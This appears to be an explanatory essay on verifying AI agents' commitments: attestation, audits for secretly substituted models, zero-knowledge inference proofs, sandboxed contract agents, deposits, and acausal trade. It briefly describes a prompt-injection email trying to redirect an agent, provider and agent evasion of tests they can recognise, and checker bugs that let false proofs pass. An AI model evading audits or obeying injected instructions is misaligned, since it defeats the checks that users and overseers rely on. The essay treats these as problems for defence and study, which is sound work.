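| Remote attestation | Identity of the public part, and persistence if the program holds a key | One answer, or until the program stops | The hardware's maker and its physical security |
| Statistical test of answers | Identity, on average | The period of the test | A provider that can't recognise the test |
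| Published hash of a model | None alone, but it helps others check identity and persistence | Until the next update | The provider's word, until someone checks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Identity of the model behind an answer | That answer, but anyone can check it years later | Cryptography and correct software |
| Duplicate processing by rivals | Identity, and control over what leaves a building | While both sides keep checking | The buyer's own computers and physical inspections |

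None of these methods supports the predictability condition by itself. Even a perfect guarantee that a certain neural network is running doesn't let the buyer predict what it will do, and some of the methods are designed to keep the network's weights secret.

### Testing for a substituted model

A company that sells access to a large AI model can save money by secretly serving a smaller one. A customer can check for this by asking the same questions many times and comparing the answers with those of the real model.

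Suppose the real model answers a certain question "yes" 60% of the time and the cheaper one 40% of the time. If the company always serves the cheaper model, the customer needs about 54 answers for the gap to be three times the typical sampling error. If it serves the cheaper model for only one request in ten, the rate falls from 60% to 58%, and the customer needs about 5,400.

Song, citing a 2025 paper on such audits by Cai and co-authors, writes that substitution at low rates can't be detected from the visible text alone. The customer also needs to know how the real model answers, which is easy if its weights are public but not if only the company has them. A company that recognises the test questions can send only those to the real model, just as an agent that recognises a simulation can behave well only in the simulation.

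Customers who have the weights can run more precise tests. They can compare a fingerprint of the network's internal activity with one from their own run, or repeat the computation with the same random numbers. According to Song, these tests are effective, but customers of closed models never have the data to run them.

Such tests suit a customer who buys thousands of answers and wants to know whether most are genuine. They are of little use in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one answer counts and a different model may have produced it.

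### Giving models a build identity

Reproducible builds let developers connect a program's source code to the file that people run. Anyone who compiles the published source gets a bit-for-bit identical file and can compare its hash with the official version's. Attestation depends on this because the verifier has to work out what measurement to expect. If the build isn't reproducible, a harmless difference such as a date stored in the file changes the hash, and an honest seller fails the inspection.

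Commercial services usually identify an AI model only by name. A company can change the model behind the name overnight, so a safety report about "Model 4.5" may not describe the system customers use the next day. Some researchers propose adding a hash of each released version to its name. The company would run its safety tests in a trusted execution environment that records every input and answer. It would also deposit the exact model with a third party, which would release it once the information in it is no longer dangerous. Anyone could then check the hash and repeat the tests.

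Until that release, the hash alone doesn't prove which model a company is running, because the company can report the hash of one model and serve another. But the hash makes the company's claim precise enough to check with attestation or a cryptographic proof. It also helps with persistence, since a company that reports hashes honestly can't update a model unnoticed.

Repeating a test exactly is difficult. Language models usually calculate with rounded decimal numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which changes with the number of requests a server handles at once. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one different word changes every word after it. An honest company might therefore fail a check unless it removes this variation first.

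### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, it shows that the weights with a particular fingerprint produced a given reply to a given prompt. The provider publishes the fingerprint once and attaches a proof to each reply. Customers don't need to see the weights or trust any chip maker.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which Anthropic tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so 1,000 tokens take about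 nine seconds on average.

This still takes a lot of computation. FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Each proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer needs about 17 seconds to check it. Few people would accept this overhead for casual conversation, but it is small for a decision about Alice's $100,000.

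Solberg explains that FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability after the given text. That is enough if the model has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, but not if the important part of a reply comes later. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short.

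Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including any random choices and the point where the model stops. Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds at a cost of 6.4 cents. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. Each proof also reveals a little about the model, and after about 19,000 proofs an observer could work out the weights. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

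Both systems avoid the rounding problem by generating proofs for a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. The proofs apply to what customers receive only if the provider serves that version. For Sable, that version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time.

Checking only a sample of the computation takes much less time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In the paper's own method, the provider commits to all the intermediate results, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the ones along a path through the network. Revealing them adds very little time, but the customer also sees the weights on that path.

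Song's system combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and leaves the provider's normal service unchanged. By default, it accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation or just under half of the tokens are wrong. This limit is meant to catch a provider who saves money by using a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a provider can escape detection after changing a single word in a long reply, such as "cooperate" in a negotiation.

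A proof of this kind covers a computation, not a particular machine or agent. Song notes that a provider could run the required computation after sending the reply, although that would save no money. Agents also use tools, and a dishonest provider could invent the tools' results. Partly for this reason, *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that cover an agent's entire run.

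The software that checks the proofs has to be correct too. FlashProve's developers wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. The faster everyday verifier gave the same result as the slow one on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean proofs and the running code all match.

### Rivals with separate computers

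Two governments that want to limit each other's use of AI may not accept any chip as neutral. In decades of arms control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust. Each government would accept its own computers, so under a recent proposal both would process the same data separately.

In this design, an operator runs a data centre and a verifier checks what it does. All data enters and leaves the building through optical fibres. A splitter with no electronics sends a copy of everything that leaves to the verifier's own computer inside the building. That computer may send out only hashes. The operator calculates the same hashes and checks that they match before any are sent, so the verifier can't smuggle out secrets.

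Later, the verifier picks some outputs at random. In a sealed room in the data centre, the operator supplies the original input and the model's weights, and both sides' computers repeat the calculation. If the result matches the recorded hash and the task was allowed, the verifier's computer reports only that the output passed. The operator can't substitute a different input or different weights, because the result would no longer match the hash.

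The number of checks needed depends on how much cheating the verifier is prepared to miss, not on the size of the data centre. If 1% of the outputs break the agreement, the chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, if *n* random checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of the outputs break the agreement.

Random checks of outputs work well for a treaty that limits how a data centre spends most of its time, but they are much less likely to catch a single decisive act. If only one output in a million matters, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including it, and even 10,000 have a 1% chance. The verifier can improve these odds by choosing which outputs to check, but only if something marks the important one as suspicious.

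Unlike the other methods, the copy of all outgoing data gives the verifier some evidence about control. An operator can't send an order from the building without leaving a hash of it, though it could send the same order from somewhere else. Both sides also have to keep inspecting the building for hidden cables. The proposal is at an early stage and deals mainly with finished models. Training is harder to check because it can run for a long time without a clear output, and repeating it may occupy the entire data centre.

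## When does a verified program bind the agent behind it?

Suppose a buyer has read a seller's program, the hardware has attested that this program is running, and nobody changes it before the deal closes. The program orders delivery. The seller then phones the warehouse and cancels the delivery, so the buyer gets nothing.

The attestation was accurate, so a better one wouldn't have helped. The deal failed the control condition because the program didn't decide every action that mattered to the buyer. A principal can meet this condition by giving up the means to bypass the program. If that isn't possible, the two sides can try to make bypassing it unprofitable.

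### The mechanism and its surroundings

A child asks for a new video game and promises not to play it during exam week. The parent puts the game and the console in a safe with a time lock. The parent can inspect the safe and become quite sure that nobody will play on that console before the week is over, but can't learn from the inspection whether the child will play on a console at a friend's house.

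With the safe, the parent no longer relies on the child's willpower, but on the lock and on whatever else has to be true for a closed safe to mean that the child isn't playing. The parent can test the lock, but usually judges the other conditions by common sense and knowledge of the child, so can rarely be as certain of them.

Two cryptocurrency disasters show how differently the two can fail. Both involved smart contracts, programs that a network of computers runs jointly and that can hold digital money. The DAO, a crowdfunded investment fund, started in 2016 as a smart contract on the Ethereum network. Within months, attackers drained about $50 million from it. The contract sent money out before it updated the owner's balance, so a withdrawal could trigger another withdrawal from the same balance. An attempt to prove that the contract never overpaid anyone could have exposed this flaw in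 the mechanism.

Terra's contract did exactly what its code required in 2022, yet about $45 billion in market value disappeared in less than a week. Terra issued UST, a coin meant to stay worth one dollar, and the contract let anyone swap one UST for a dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA. When people lost confidence and rushed to swap, they created so much new LUNA that its price fell, so each further swap created even more of it. No proof about the code could have prevented this, because the price of LUNA depended on what people outside the program would pay for it.

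After the attack on The DAO, Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the network's records that gave the investors their money back. A smart contract therefore binds its parties only while the people who run the network accept its results. Getting thousands of people to accept new records is still much harder than using a seller's administrator password, which takes only one person.

### Giving the program sole control

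The most direct way to secure control is to give the program sole possession of whatever the deal is about. If a seller gives a program the password to a bank account but keeps a copy, the seller can empty the account before the program pays the buyer.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, work this out for AI agents that use tools. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, whose software both sides check by attestation. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a fee of €300, and the agent can affect the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. The contract has three standing rules:

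- the trip may cost at most €2,000, including fees,
- the passport may go only to the consulate,
- every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model and prompt that both sides chose in advance.

Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it has to supply a proof that the action will keep these rules, however the outside world responds. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the action if the proof fails. In the example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. When the rooms and the visa are confirmed, the agent proves that the job is complete and the Airlock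 releases the fee without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

The family never has to read or predict the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold throughout the contract for any agent, even a malicious one, if certain assumptions about the Airlock, its tools and the outside services are true. This is a large advantage when the agent is a neural network, because the predictability condition applies only to a short list of rules and the program that enforces them.

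Control can still fail if those assumptions are false. The agent must have no channel other than the Airlock, and the payment company must accept instructions only from the Airlock. The Airlock must also record each payment before sending the instruction, because a hotel could charge the account as soon as the instruction arrives. If a hotel adds a fee that the payment company should have blocked, the records will show a trip within budget even though the family paid more.

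Records can also be accurate without protecting anyone. A booking confirmation from Monday remains genuine if the hotel cancels the room on Tuesday. An agency could collect its fee and then phone the hotel to cancel, leaving the family without a room even though every record is accurate. To prevent this, the hotel would have to promise to hold the room, or to accept changes only through the Airlock.

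The rules may be wrong, for example if they require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The proof checker may also have bugs. Using Claude Opus 4.6, Tristan Stérin found seven ways to make Rocq, a system similar to Lean, accept a proof of something false. Developers fixed these errors. Running several independent checkers makes it less likely that another error would let a false proof through.

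### Deposits and who reports a breach

A program can control money and passwords more easily than it can control a warehouse full of goods. If a deal involves something the program can't control, the program can hold a deposit and take it from a party that breaks the deal.

Bobble gains $125,000 by cheating Alice, so a deposit of that size removes the temptation if she can always prove a theft. If she can prove only 80% of thefts, Bobble loses 80% of the deposit on average when he cheats, so the deposit must be at least $156,250. In general, it must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the probability of losing the deposit.

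The gain from cheating isn't always known in advance. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, looked for lessons in attacks on blockchains, the shared records on which smart contracts run. They distinguish mechanisms that make cheating impossible from those that monitor the parties and penalise cheats. Penalties work badly when a rare opportunity pays far more than usual, and they mention an incident that caused a loss of $20 million. Bobble's deposit would likewise stop protecting Alice if her savings grew to a million dollars.

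A program that confiscates deposits after a breach needs a way to detect the breach. A smart contract can check whether a payment arrived on its own network, but it needs someone's report to establish whether a parcel arrived at a house. Alice could file a false report to collect Bobble's deposit, and Bobble, if it did the reporting, could deny a real breach. Sun and colleagues point out that even a perfectly credible commitment can go wrong because its inputs are false.

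Whoever operates the mechanism may have their own interests. On a blockchain, a block producer decides which pending transactions to include and in what order. A producer who sees that an agent is about to buy a large amount of a coin can buy some first, let the agent's purchase raise the price, and then sell. The smart contract runs correctly, but the agent pays more. An agent might also flood the network with messages so that a rival's commitment doesn't arrive in time.

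Few of the systems AI agents now use to deal with each other include such a remedy. In *PACT*, a draft standard by an independent author, Sharma (2026) writes that existing specifications let agents prove their identity, delegate authority, record their actions and move money, but that none makes one party financially answerable to another for failing to deliver a result. The draft would add a liability clause that both sides sign and that also applies to subcontractors.

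### Promises that others can check afterwards

Instead of using a safe, the parent could install an app that sends an alert whenever someone starts the game. This is ex post verification, which means the parent finds out only after the child has broken the promise. The alert deters the child only if the parent will act on it.

Such promises have an advantage over inspected code because nobody has to establish which code made the decision, or whether code made it at all. If the seller promises that the goods will arrive and then cancels the order by phone, the seller has broken the promise, whatever program was running.

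*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies what players can gain from promises when others can detect a breach by watching the game. The simplest kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise not to defect, they both cooperate and get 3 each, instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected. If only one promises, the other defects and the one who promised gets 0, so each should make the promise only on condition that the other does.

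Their second kind of promise handles cases where the players can't agree on a compromise. In their example, melting ice has opened a sea lane between two countries. Each country can claim either the disputed part or the full lane, including the other's waters, and can back its claim with an announcement or with its navy. A country that alone claims the full lane provokes international outrage and ends up with −10, while the other gets 10. By default, both therefore claim only the disputed part:

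| | Column announces | Column sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| Row announces | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Row sends navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country may hope to get 5 because it expects the other to back down. No single agreement can satisfy both, since no outcome of the full game is worth more than 7 in total. But they can agree to play a *token game* first. Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The words have no effect by themselves, but both countries have promised to settle the real dispute in a way that gives these average payoffs:

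| | Column writes "announce" | Column writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| Row writes "announce" | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| Row writes "navy" | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the worst outcome, but this rule gives −4.) The token game therefore has the same structure as the original, with smaller stakes. If the countries choose as they would have in the real dispute, neither does worse on average. A country that would have won still gets 5, and a country in any other position gets more than it would have. The token game is therefore what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a safe Pareto improvement, which all players can accept without agreeing on who would have won.

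The countries can produce these averages with a public random draw. Suppose the row country wrote "navy" and the column country wrote "announce". Both then claim the full lane, which avoids the outrage that would follow if only one did. The draw selects the row country to send its navy two times out of three, and the column country otherwise. The country that sends its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1, so the row country averages 5 and the column country averages 2. If both wrote "navy", they flip a fair coin to choose between war and a peaceful settlement, for an average of −4.

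After the draw, each country has a reason to break its promise. The country that must make the weaker claim would get −1 by keeping its promise. If it secretly decides to claim only the disputed part, the other country is the only one making an outrageous claim, and the promise-breaker gets 10. This gain of 11 is the largest possible from any breach in this arrangement, so the punishment must lower the promise-breaker's payoff by at least 11. For disarmament in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it must lower the payoff by at least 2.

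The promises themselves carry no punishment for breaking them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that punishment could come from a damaged reputation or from a court that enforces a contract. They think outside enforcement nearly always requires that others can see a breach afterwards, but this isn't sufficient. Most senders in Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma broke their promise to cooperate, since they faced no penalty for doing so.

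Finding a helpful promise can also be difficult. A computer can quickly tell whether a game has a beneficial token game that uses random draws. Telling whether it has a beneficial disarmament is NP-complete, so no known method does this quickly for every large game.

### A proof that assumes honest reports

In Aumann's game, CliqueBot protects its owner from cooperating alone. A device that binds both players can do the same. Suppose each player privately tells the device "cooperate" or "safe". If both said "cooperate", the device makes both cooperate. Otherwise, it makes both play safe. A player who says "cooperate" then gets 9 or 7, and one who says "safe" always gets 7.

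Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), proves a result of this kind in Lean for Stag Hunts, the family of games that includes Aumann's. When all the agents act through a wrapper that binds them to what they declare, declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium for which no other is better for everyone. The proof covers two players with equal or unequal payoffs, as well as larger groups.

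The agents can be opaque language models, since none has to read another's code. Ondras contrasts this with earlier work that required agents to read each other's code or existed only on paper. The "only on paper" description is out of date, because Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised open-source game theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of them in about two months.

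The wrapper relies on an oracle, a source of information that the program can't check for itself, and the theorem assumes that the oracle is truthful. Ondras states this assumption in Lean and gives examples of one oracle that satisfies it and one that doesn't. The second example shows that an oracle isn't necessarily truthful, so someone has to establish truthfulness separately for each system. Ondras only sketches how attestation and digital identity documents might help do that.

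The theorem also requires every agent to go through the wrapper. This is easier to arrange in a Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a Stag Hunt player who expects the other to cooperate gains nothing by bypassing the wrapper.

### Binding commitments that collide

Making commitments easier to verify isn't always an improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflicts between AI systems, expects that powerful AIs might commit themselves by deploying successors bound to instructions that others can audit. In a 2026 research agenda, it describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, and the other needs some time to verify that it has done so.

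If only one AI locks its successor into demanding 60%, the other can't change that demand and does best to accept the remaining 40%. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit first. But if both commit before either has finished verifying, their demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down. The result is a conflict that neither AI wanted, even if every inspection is accurate. If the demands had been unverifiable, each AI could have treated the other's as non-binding and kept negotiating.

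The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an AI known to back down invites large demands. Having each AI demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment may therefore not work, and each might prefer a commitment without an escape clause.

The two AIs could instead keep their demands and make a clash less destructive. They might agree in advance to simulate the war that would follow and honour the simulation's result. Like the token game, this can help both sides without settling what division is fair. It fails if expecting a less destructive conflict leads either side to demand more, so each has to be confident that the other's demands don't depend on the agreement. An AI that has already locked in a crude demand may also be unable to join.

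### Testing the surroundings

*Scaling Trust* (2026) is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. It aims to let AI agents make secure contracts with each other without intermediaries. It has a budget of £49.8 million, according to ARIA, and funds open-source tools, basic research and a series of competitions.

In verifiable forgetting, one of the programme's examples, a person lets a lender see their financial history and later receives cryptographic proof that the lender has deleted it. Such a proof could be convincing for data that never left a sealed processor. But it couldn't rule out that an employee had photographed the screen, so the lender would have to let only the program see the history.

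Such problems are hard to find just by studying a mechanism, and competitions may find them more easily. ARIA plans to open an Arena in Britain, a physical space where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The opening has been delayed from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027, so there are no results yet.

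### Back to the warehouse

A verified program can discourage a seller from cancelling a shipment by phone even if it fails the control condition because it doesn't control the warehouse. Suppose the program holds the buyer's payment, releases it to the seller only when the carrier reports a delivery, and otherwise returns it to the buyer. The seller can still phone the warehouse to cancel, but then won't be paid.

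The buyer still depends on the carrier, whom the seller might bribe to report a delivery that never happened. A deposit from the carrier can deter this if it exceeds what a false report is worth and the buyer can prove that nothing arrived. If the parcel contains the wrong goods, someone has to open it and judge, and the deal then depends on an arbitrator whose decision the program will carry out, or on a court that can make the seller pay.

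## Why can causally isolated agents not check each other's code?

The buyer who pays through a program still relies on a carrier's report, and every other safeguard discussed so far also needs something to pass between the two sides. Two agents are *causally isolated* if neither can affect the other in any way, even by sending a signal. Parts of the universe may be so far apart that light from one will never reach the other, and agents in those parts would be permanently isolated.

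*Acausal trade*, the first in a 2017 series of posts by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a simple model in which each agent acts only in its own room. An agent can give up some of what it wants in order to make something that an agent in another room wants. The agents never interact and can't be sure that the others exist. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a game-theoretic study of a related kind of cooperation, calls Armstrong's series the most important related work.

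Suppose there are two rooms. The agent in room 1 wants as many paintings as possible to exist, wherever they are, and the agent in room 2 wants as many songs as possible. Each happens to have better materials for the other's art, so it can make either one work of the kind it wants or three of the kind the other wants. The payoffs, with room 1 first, are:

| | Room 2 makes paintings | Room 2 makes songs |
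|---|---|---|
| Room 1 makes songs | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Room 1 makes paintings | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which successful cheating yields 4 instead of 5. In *acausal trade*, each isolated agent benefits the other because of what it infers about the other's choice. Here, each agent would make the other's art and never see the works made in return.

The agent in room 1 also has to consider that room 2 may be empty. Even if it were certain that any occupant would choose as it does, it would be giving up one painting for a chance at three. The trade is worthwhile only if the probability that room 2 is occupied is at least one third.

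### What every check depends on

Checking an agent's code means comparing a claim about the agent with something the agent causes, such as a text on its computer, an answer to a question, a signature, or a breach that others can see. An isolated agent causes nothing in the other's room, so the other has nothing to compare the claim with. Each of the earlier methods lacks a particular link:

- *Inspection*: no copy of the running program can travel from the other agent's computer to the reader.
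- *Repeated checks*: a new question can't reach the other agent, and an answer can't come back.
- *Attestation*: the hardware can sign a report, but the report never leaves the room.
- *Joint construction*: the agents can't watch the same machine or move their resources into it.
- *Deposits*: nobody can take property from one agent and hand it to the other after a breach.
- *Punishment*: the victim can't see the breach, and couldn't do anything to the offender anyway.

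A go-between can't supply the missing link, because anyone who could carry a message from one room to the other would end the isolation.

In *How processes learn*, Chandy and Misra (1985) proved a general result of this kind for networks of computers. If a computer doesn't know a fact about the state of the other computers and later does, it must have received a message in between. In their model, a computer has access to its own state, including the messages it has received, but not to the state of any other computer. It *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every possible history of the network that is consistent with its own state.

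Suppose two agents are in separate rooms with no messages passing between them, and the agent in room 2 could be running either CliqueBot or DefectBot. Any possible history of room 1 can occur together with any possible history of room 2. Everything the agent in room 1 has seen is therefore consistent with both programs, and so is anything it could see later.

An isolated agent can't learn anything about the other agent's code from silence, because it hears nothing whatever the other agent does. Silence is informative in other cases. If a seller would certainly warn the buyer before changing its program, the buyer can infer from a day without a warning that nothing has changed.

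The theorem is about knowledge in a strict sense, and Chandy and Misra note that most of their results don't carry over to belief. The agent in room 1 may have good reasons to think that CliqueBot is more likely than DefectBot, but it can't get them by checking.

Agents don't have to be in contact while they act, as long as the right code reached them beforehand. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their answers at the same moment. Neither computer affects the other, but one can't print "cooperate" while the other prints "defect", because FairBot cooperates only after it has proved that its opponent will. He presents this as a challenge to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects. FairBot's opponent can't affect FairBot's answer, but it also can't treat the two answers as independent.

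Unlike both FairBots, Armstrong's agents aren't given each other's source code. In a program game, such as the version by Critch and colleagues, the rules give each agent the other's code, so someone has delivered the correct text to both. If FairBot had to guess its opponent's code instead, it could prove that the guessed program cooperates and output "cooperate" when its actual opponent is DefectBot.

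### Inspecting a model

An isolated agent with unlimited computing power could list every possible text up to a given length, but it couldn't tell from the list which program is running in room 2. The list would include the other agent's program, if that program is short enough, but it would also include DefectBot. With a limit of 1,000 bits, the list would have about 2 × 10^301 entries. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 post that defends the idea of such trades, points out that there are far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to predict their particular decisions accurately.

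More realistically, the agent would work out what kind of program is likely and build a model of it. Suppose that room 1 runs *p* and has a model *m* of the other agent, while room 2 runs *q* and has a model *n*. The moves are

- run(*p*, *m*) for room 1,
- run(*q*, *n*) for room 2.

The moves have the same form when players disclose code that nobody can check, but a causally isolated agent has written the code it reads, so no other agent has chosen that code to deceive it or promised to run it.

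The agent in room 1 can examine *m* as thoroughly as it likes. If *m* is CliqueBot, the agent can run it, or prove that it cooperates with every exact copy of itself. Like the facts of arithmetic, these facts are the same in every possible history, so the agent can learn them without receiving a message. But whether anyone in room 2 is running *m* is a fact about room 2, which the agent can't learn by examining *m*.

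The agent can therefore fully meet the predictability condition for *m* without learning anything about identity, persistence or control. In a large enough universe, CliqueBot may well be running somewhere, perhaps as an exercise on a student's computer, where it has no paint and decides nothing.

Running more simulations doesn't help, because if *m* uses no random numbers, it gives the same answer every time. Alice could learn something by simulating Bobble's AI because the programmer was running the actual AI.

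In the comments on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, one participant nevertheless suggests that agents in a classic acausal trade usually want to verify that the other is cooperating. If the agents are isolated, each can only check that its model of the other cooperates.

An agent can also settle the answer in advance by its choice of model, as when it models only a grateful painter in room 2. Another commenter on the 2026 post compares acausal trade to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The wager leaves out other possible gods, who might reward different beliefs. Similarly, for any imagined partner who would reward songs, one can imagine another who wants something else.

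### Separation after contact

Two agents could inspect each other perfectly and then move so far apart that no signal can pass between them. For example, the expansion of the universe could eventually cut off two civilisations from each other after they had been in contact. Unlike Armstrong's agents, each would know that the other had existed and which program it had been running.

Chandy and Misra also prove that a computer can lose knowledge about the state of the others only if it sends a message itself. Separated agents can't send any, so they keep whatever such knowledge they have. This follows from a strict definition of knowledge. If the other agent can change its program on its own, the inspector never knew which program it would run later, only which one was running at the inspection. The inspector therefore keeps its knowledge of the past and of anything the other agent can't change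 by itself.

Confidence about everything else fades with time. As in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can accept a risk of up to two thirds that the other has switched. To keep the risk below that level for a million years, the yearly chance of a switch must stay below about one in 910,000. Agents still in contact can inspect each other again when the risk gets too high.

To prepare for this, the agents could jointly build two sealed machines before they part, one for each room, and give each machine control of its room's materials. Each machine would make the agreed art and penalise its local agent for any attempt to interfere, so enforcement wouldn't require a signal from the other room. The machines would also need to be unable to learn from their surroundings.

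This is probably the best that separated agents can do, and it relies on real verification done while they were in contact. If one of the seals fails, the agent in the other room will never find out and will keep making art for a partner that has stopped.

### One-way contact

Sometimes only one agent can see the other. Historians can read what earlier generations wrote, but those generations couldn't check what the historians would do.

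*Who's afraid of acausal trades* has an example that may involve contact of this sort. A student of history discovers that a lost civilisation cared a great deal about having apples in particular places and would donate to charity in return. The student concludes that the civilisation probably has descendants who would send $50 to the student's favourite charity, and puts an apple in the right spot. The student can't contact the descendants or find out whether they paid.

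A commenter replied that the example is persuasive because readers imagine a descendant checking for the apple. If it does check, the apple causes the donation, and the trade isn't fully acausal. If the descendant can't look and donates only because it expects an apple, the charity gets the money whether or not the apple is there, so the student has no ordinary reason to leave one.

Looking also protects only the agent that looks. Suppose the agent in room 2 can see what the agent in room 1 makes before choosing. If it sees three songs, it gets 3 by making paintings and 4 by making another song. The agent in room 1 has already chosen, and will never find out what the agent in room 2 made.

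One-way contact also arises if one civilisation simulates another. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* proposes that a civilisation should be generous to those it simulates only if it sees them being generous to the civilisations they simulate in turn. The commenter thinks this could be a stable equilibrium but isn't sure we could reach it. The simulating civilisation runs the code and controls the rewards, so it can check everything, but the simulated civilisation can't check whether anyone is watching.

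The same commenter suggests a way to let both sides see each other. When a simulated civilisation runs simulations of its own, the original simulator could insert its own universe into them. But the simulator would then decide what the simulated civilisation sees. It could show CliqueBot while running DefectBot, and the simulated civilisation would have no way to check.

The simulator may want to trade with a distant civilisation that its simulation resembles. It has no contact with that civilisation, and watching the simulation closely doesn't provide any, because the simulation is just another model for this purpose.

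### Is it only a difference of degree?

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that all trade involves uncertainty. On this view, the trades people call causal are just those where the information is strong, and a trader with weaker information should offer a lower price. The post suggests distinguishing "interaction-based" trades from "information-based" ones instead.

The objection has some merit, because ordinary verification also relies on inference. A buyer who accepts an attestation infers that the chip's manufacturer was honest and that nobody had stolen the signing key. After ten rounds of taking machines apart, Bob's confidence in the last one still depends partly on how likely he initially thought Alice was to cheat.

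A good theory can also produce more confidence than a check. An isolated agent that understood very well how other minds develop might be 95% sure that room 2 contains a cooperator, while a buyer with a poor test and a shady seller might be only 60% sure.

A test with a 90% detection rate will usually give a different result if the seller installs a different program. But if the agent in room 2 replaced CliqueBot with DefectBot a moment before acting, the isolated agent's theory and all the evidence for it would be exactly the same, so the detection rate for that switch is zero.

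This affects incentives even when the 95% estimate is accurate. An inspection keeps players honest only if it exposes enough cheats, and an isolated agent can't expose any. A buyer can pay for a better test, but an isolated agent can only improve its theory, which helps it predict what the other agent will do without giving that agent a new reason to cooperate. In this respect, inspection and theory differ in kind, even when they give similar levels of confidence.

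According to the post, two agents can trade without controlling each other, as long as each acts if and only if the other does. The commenter who discussed the apple agrees that a trade with no contact in either direction would need something like this, because what the other agent expects has to depend on what one actually does, but is unsure that this dependence exists. Isolated agents can't test for it, so they would have to infer it from something they have in common, such as how they make decisions.

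## What can isolated agents infer in place of verification?

An isolated agent can't examine its counterpart's reasoning, but it can observe its own as it works on the same problem. If the two agents reason in much the same way, the first agent's decision is evidence about what the second will decide. Some philosophers and game theorists think this can give both agents a reason to cooperate.

### Hofstadter's letter

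In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to 20 friends and colleagues and asked each to choose between cooperating and defecting without contacting the others. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) retells the experiment with simpler payoffs. A player who cooperates gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

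Hofstadter argued that everyone who reasons correctly about the same problem will reach the same answer, just as every schoolchild who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39. Ideal reasoners would therefore all cooperate or all defect, and they would see which is better. He called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*.

His players didn't behave that way. Fourteen of them defected, and some of the others cooperated for unrelated reasons. One didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

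The argument doesn't need perfect agreement, though. Suppose that deciding to cooperate should raise a player's estimate of the probability that each other player cooperates by *r*. Cooperating costs the player $5, but the player can then expect 38*r* dollars more from the others, so it is worthwhile if *r* is above about 0.13.

Players can infer each other's choices from their own only if they choose for similar reasons. A near-copy of a player will almost certainly give the same answer, even if it reads the letter in a different font. But a player who cooperates because of Hofstadter's argument can't infer from that choice what 19 people who think the argument is silly will do.

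### When helping pays

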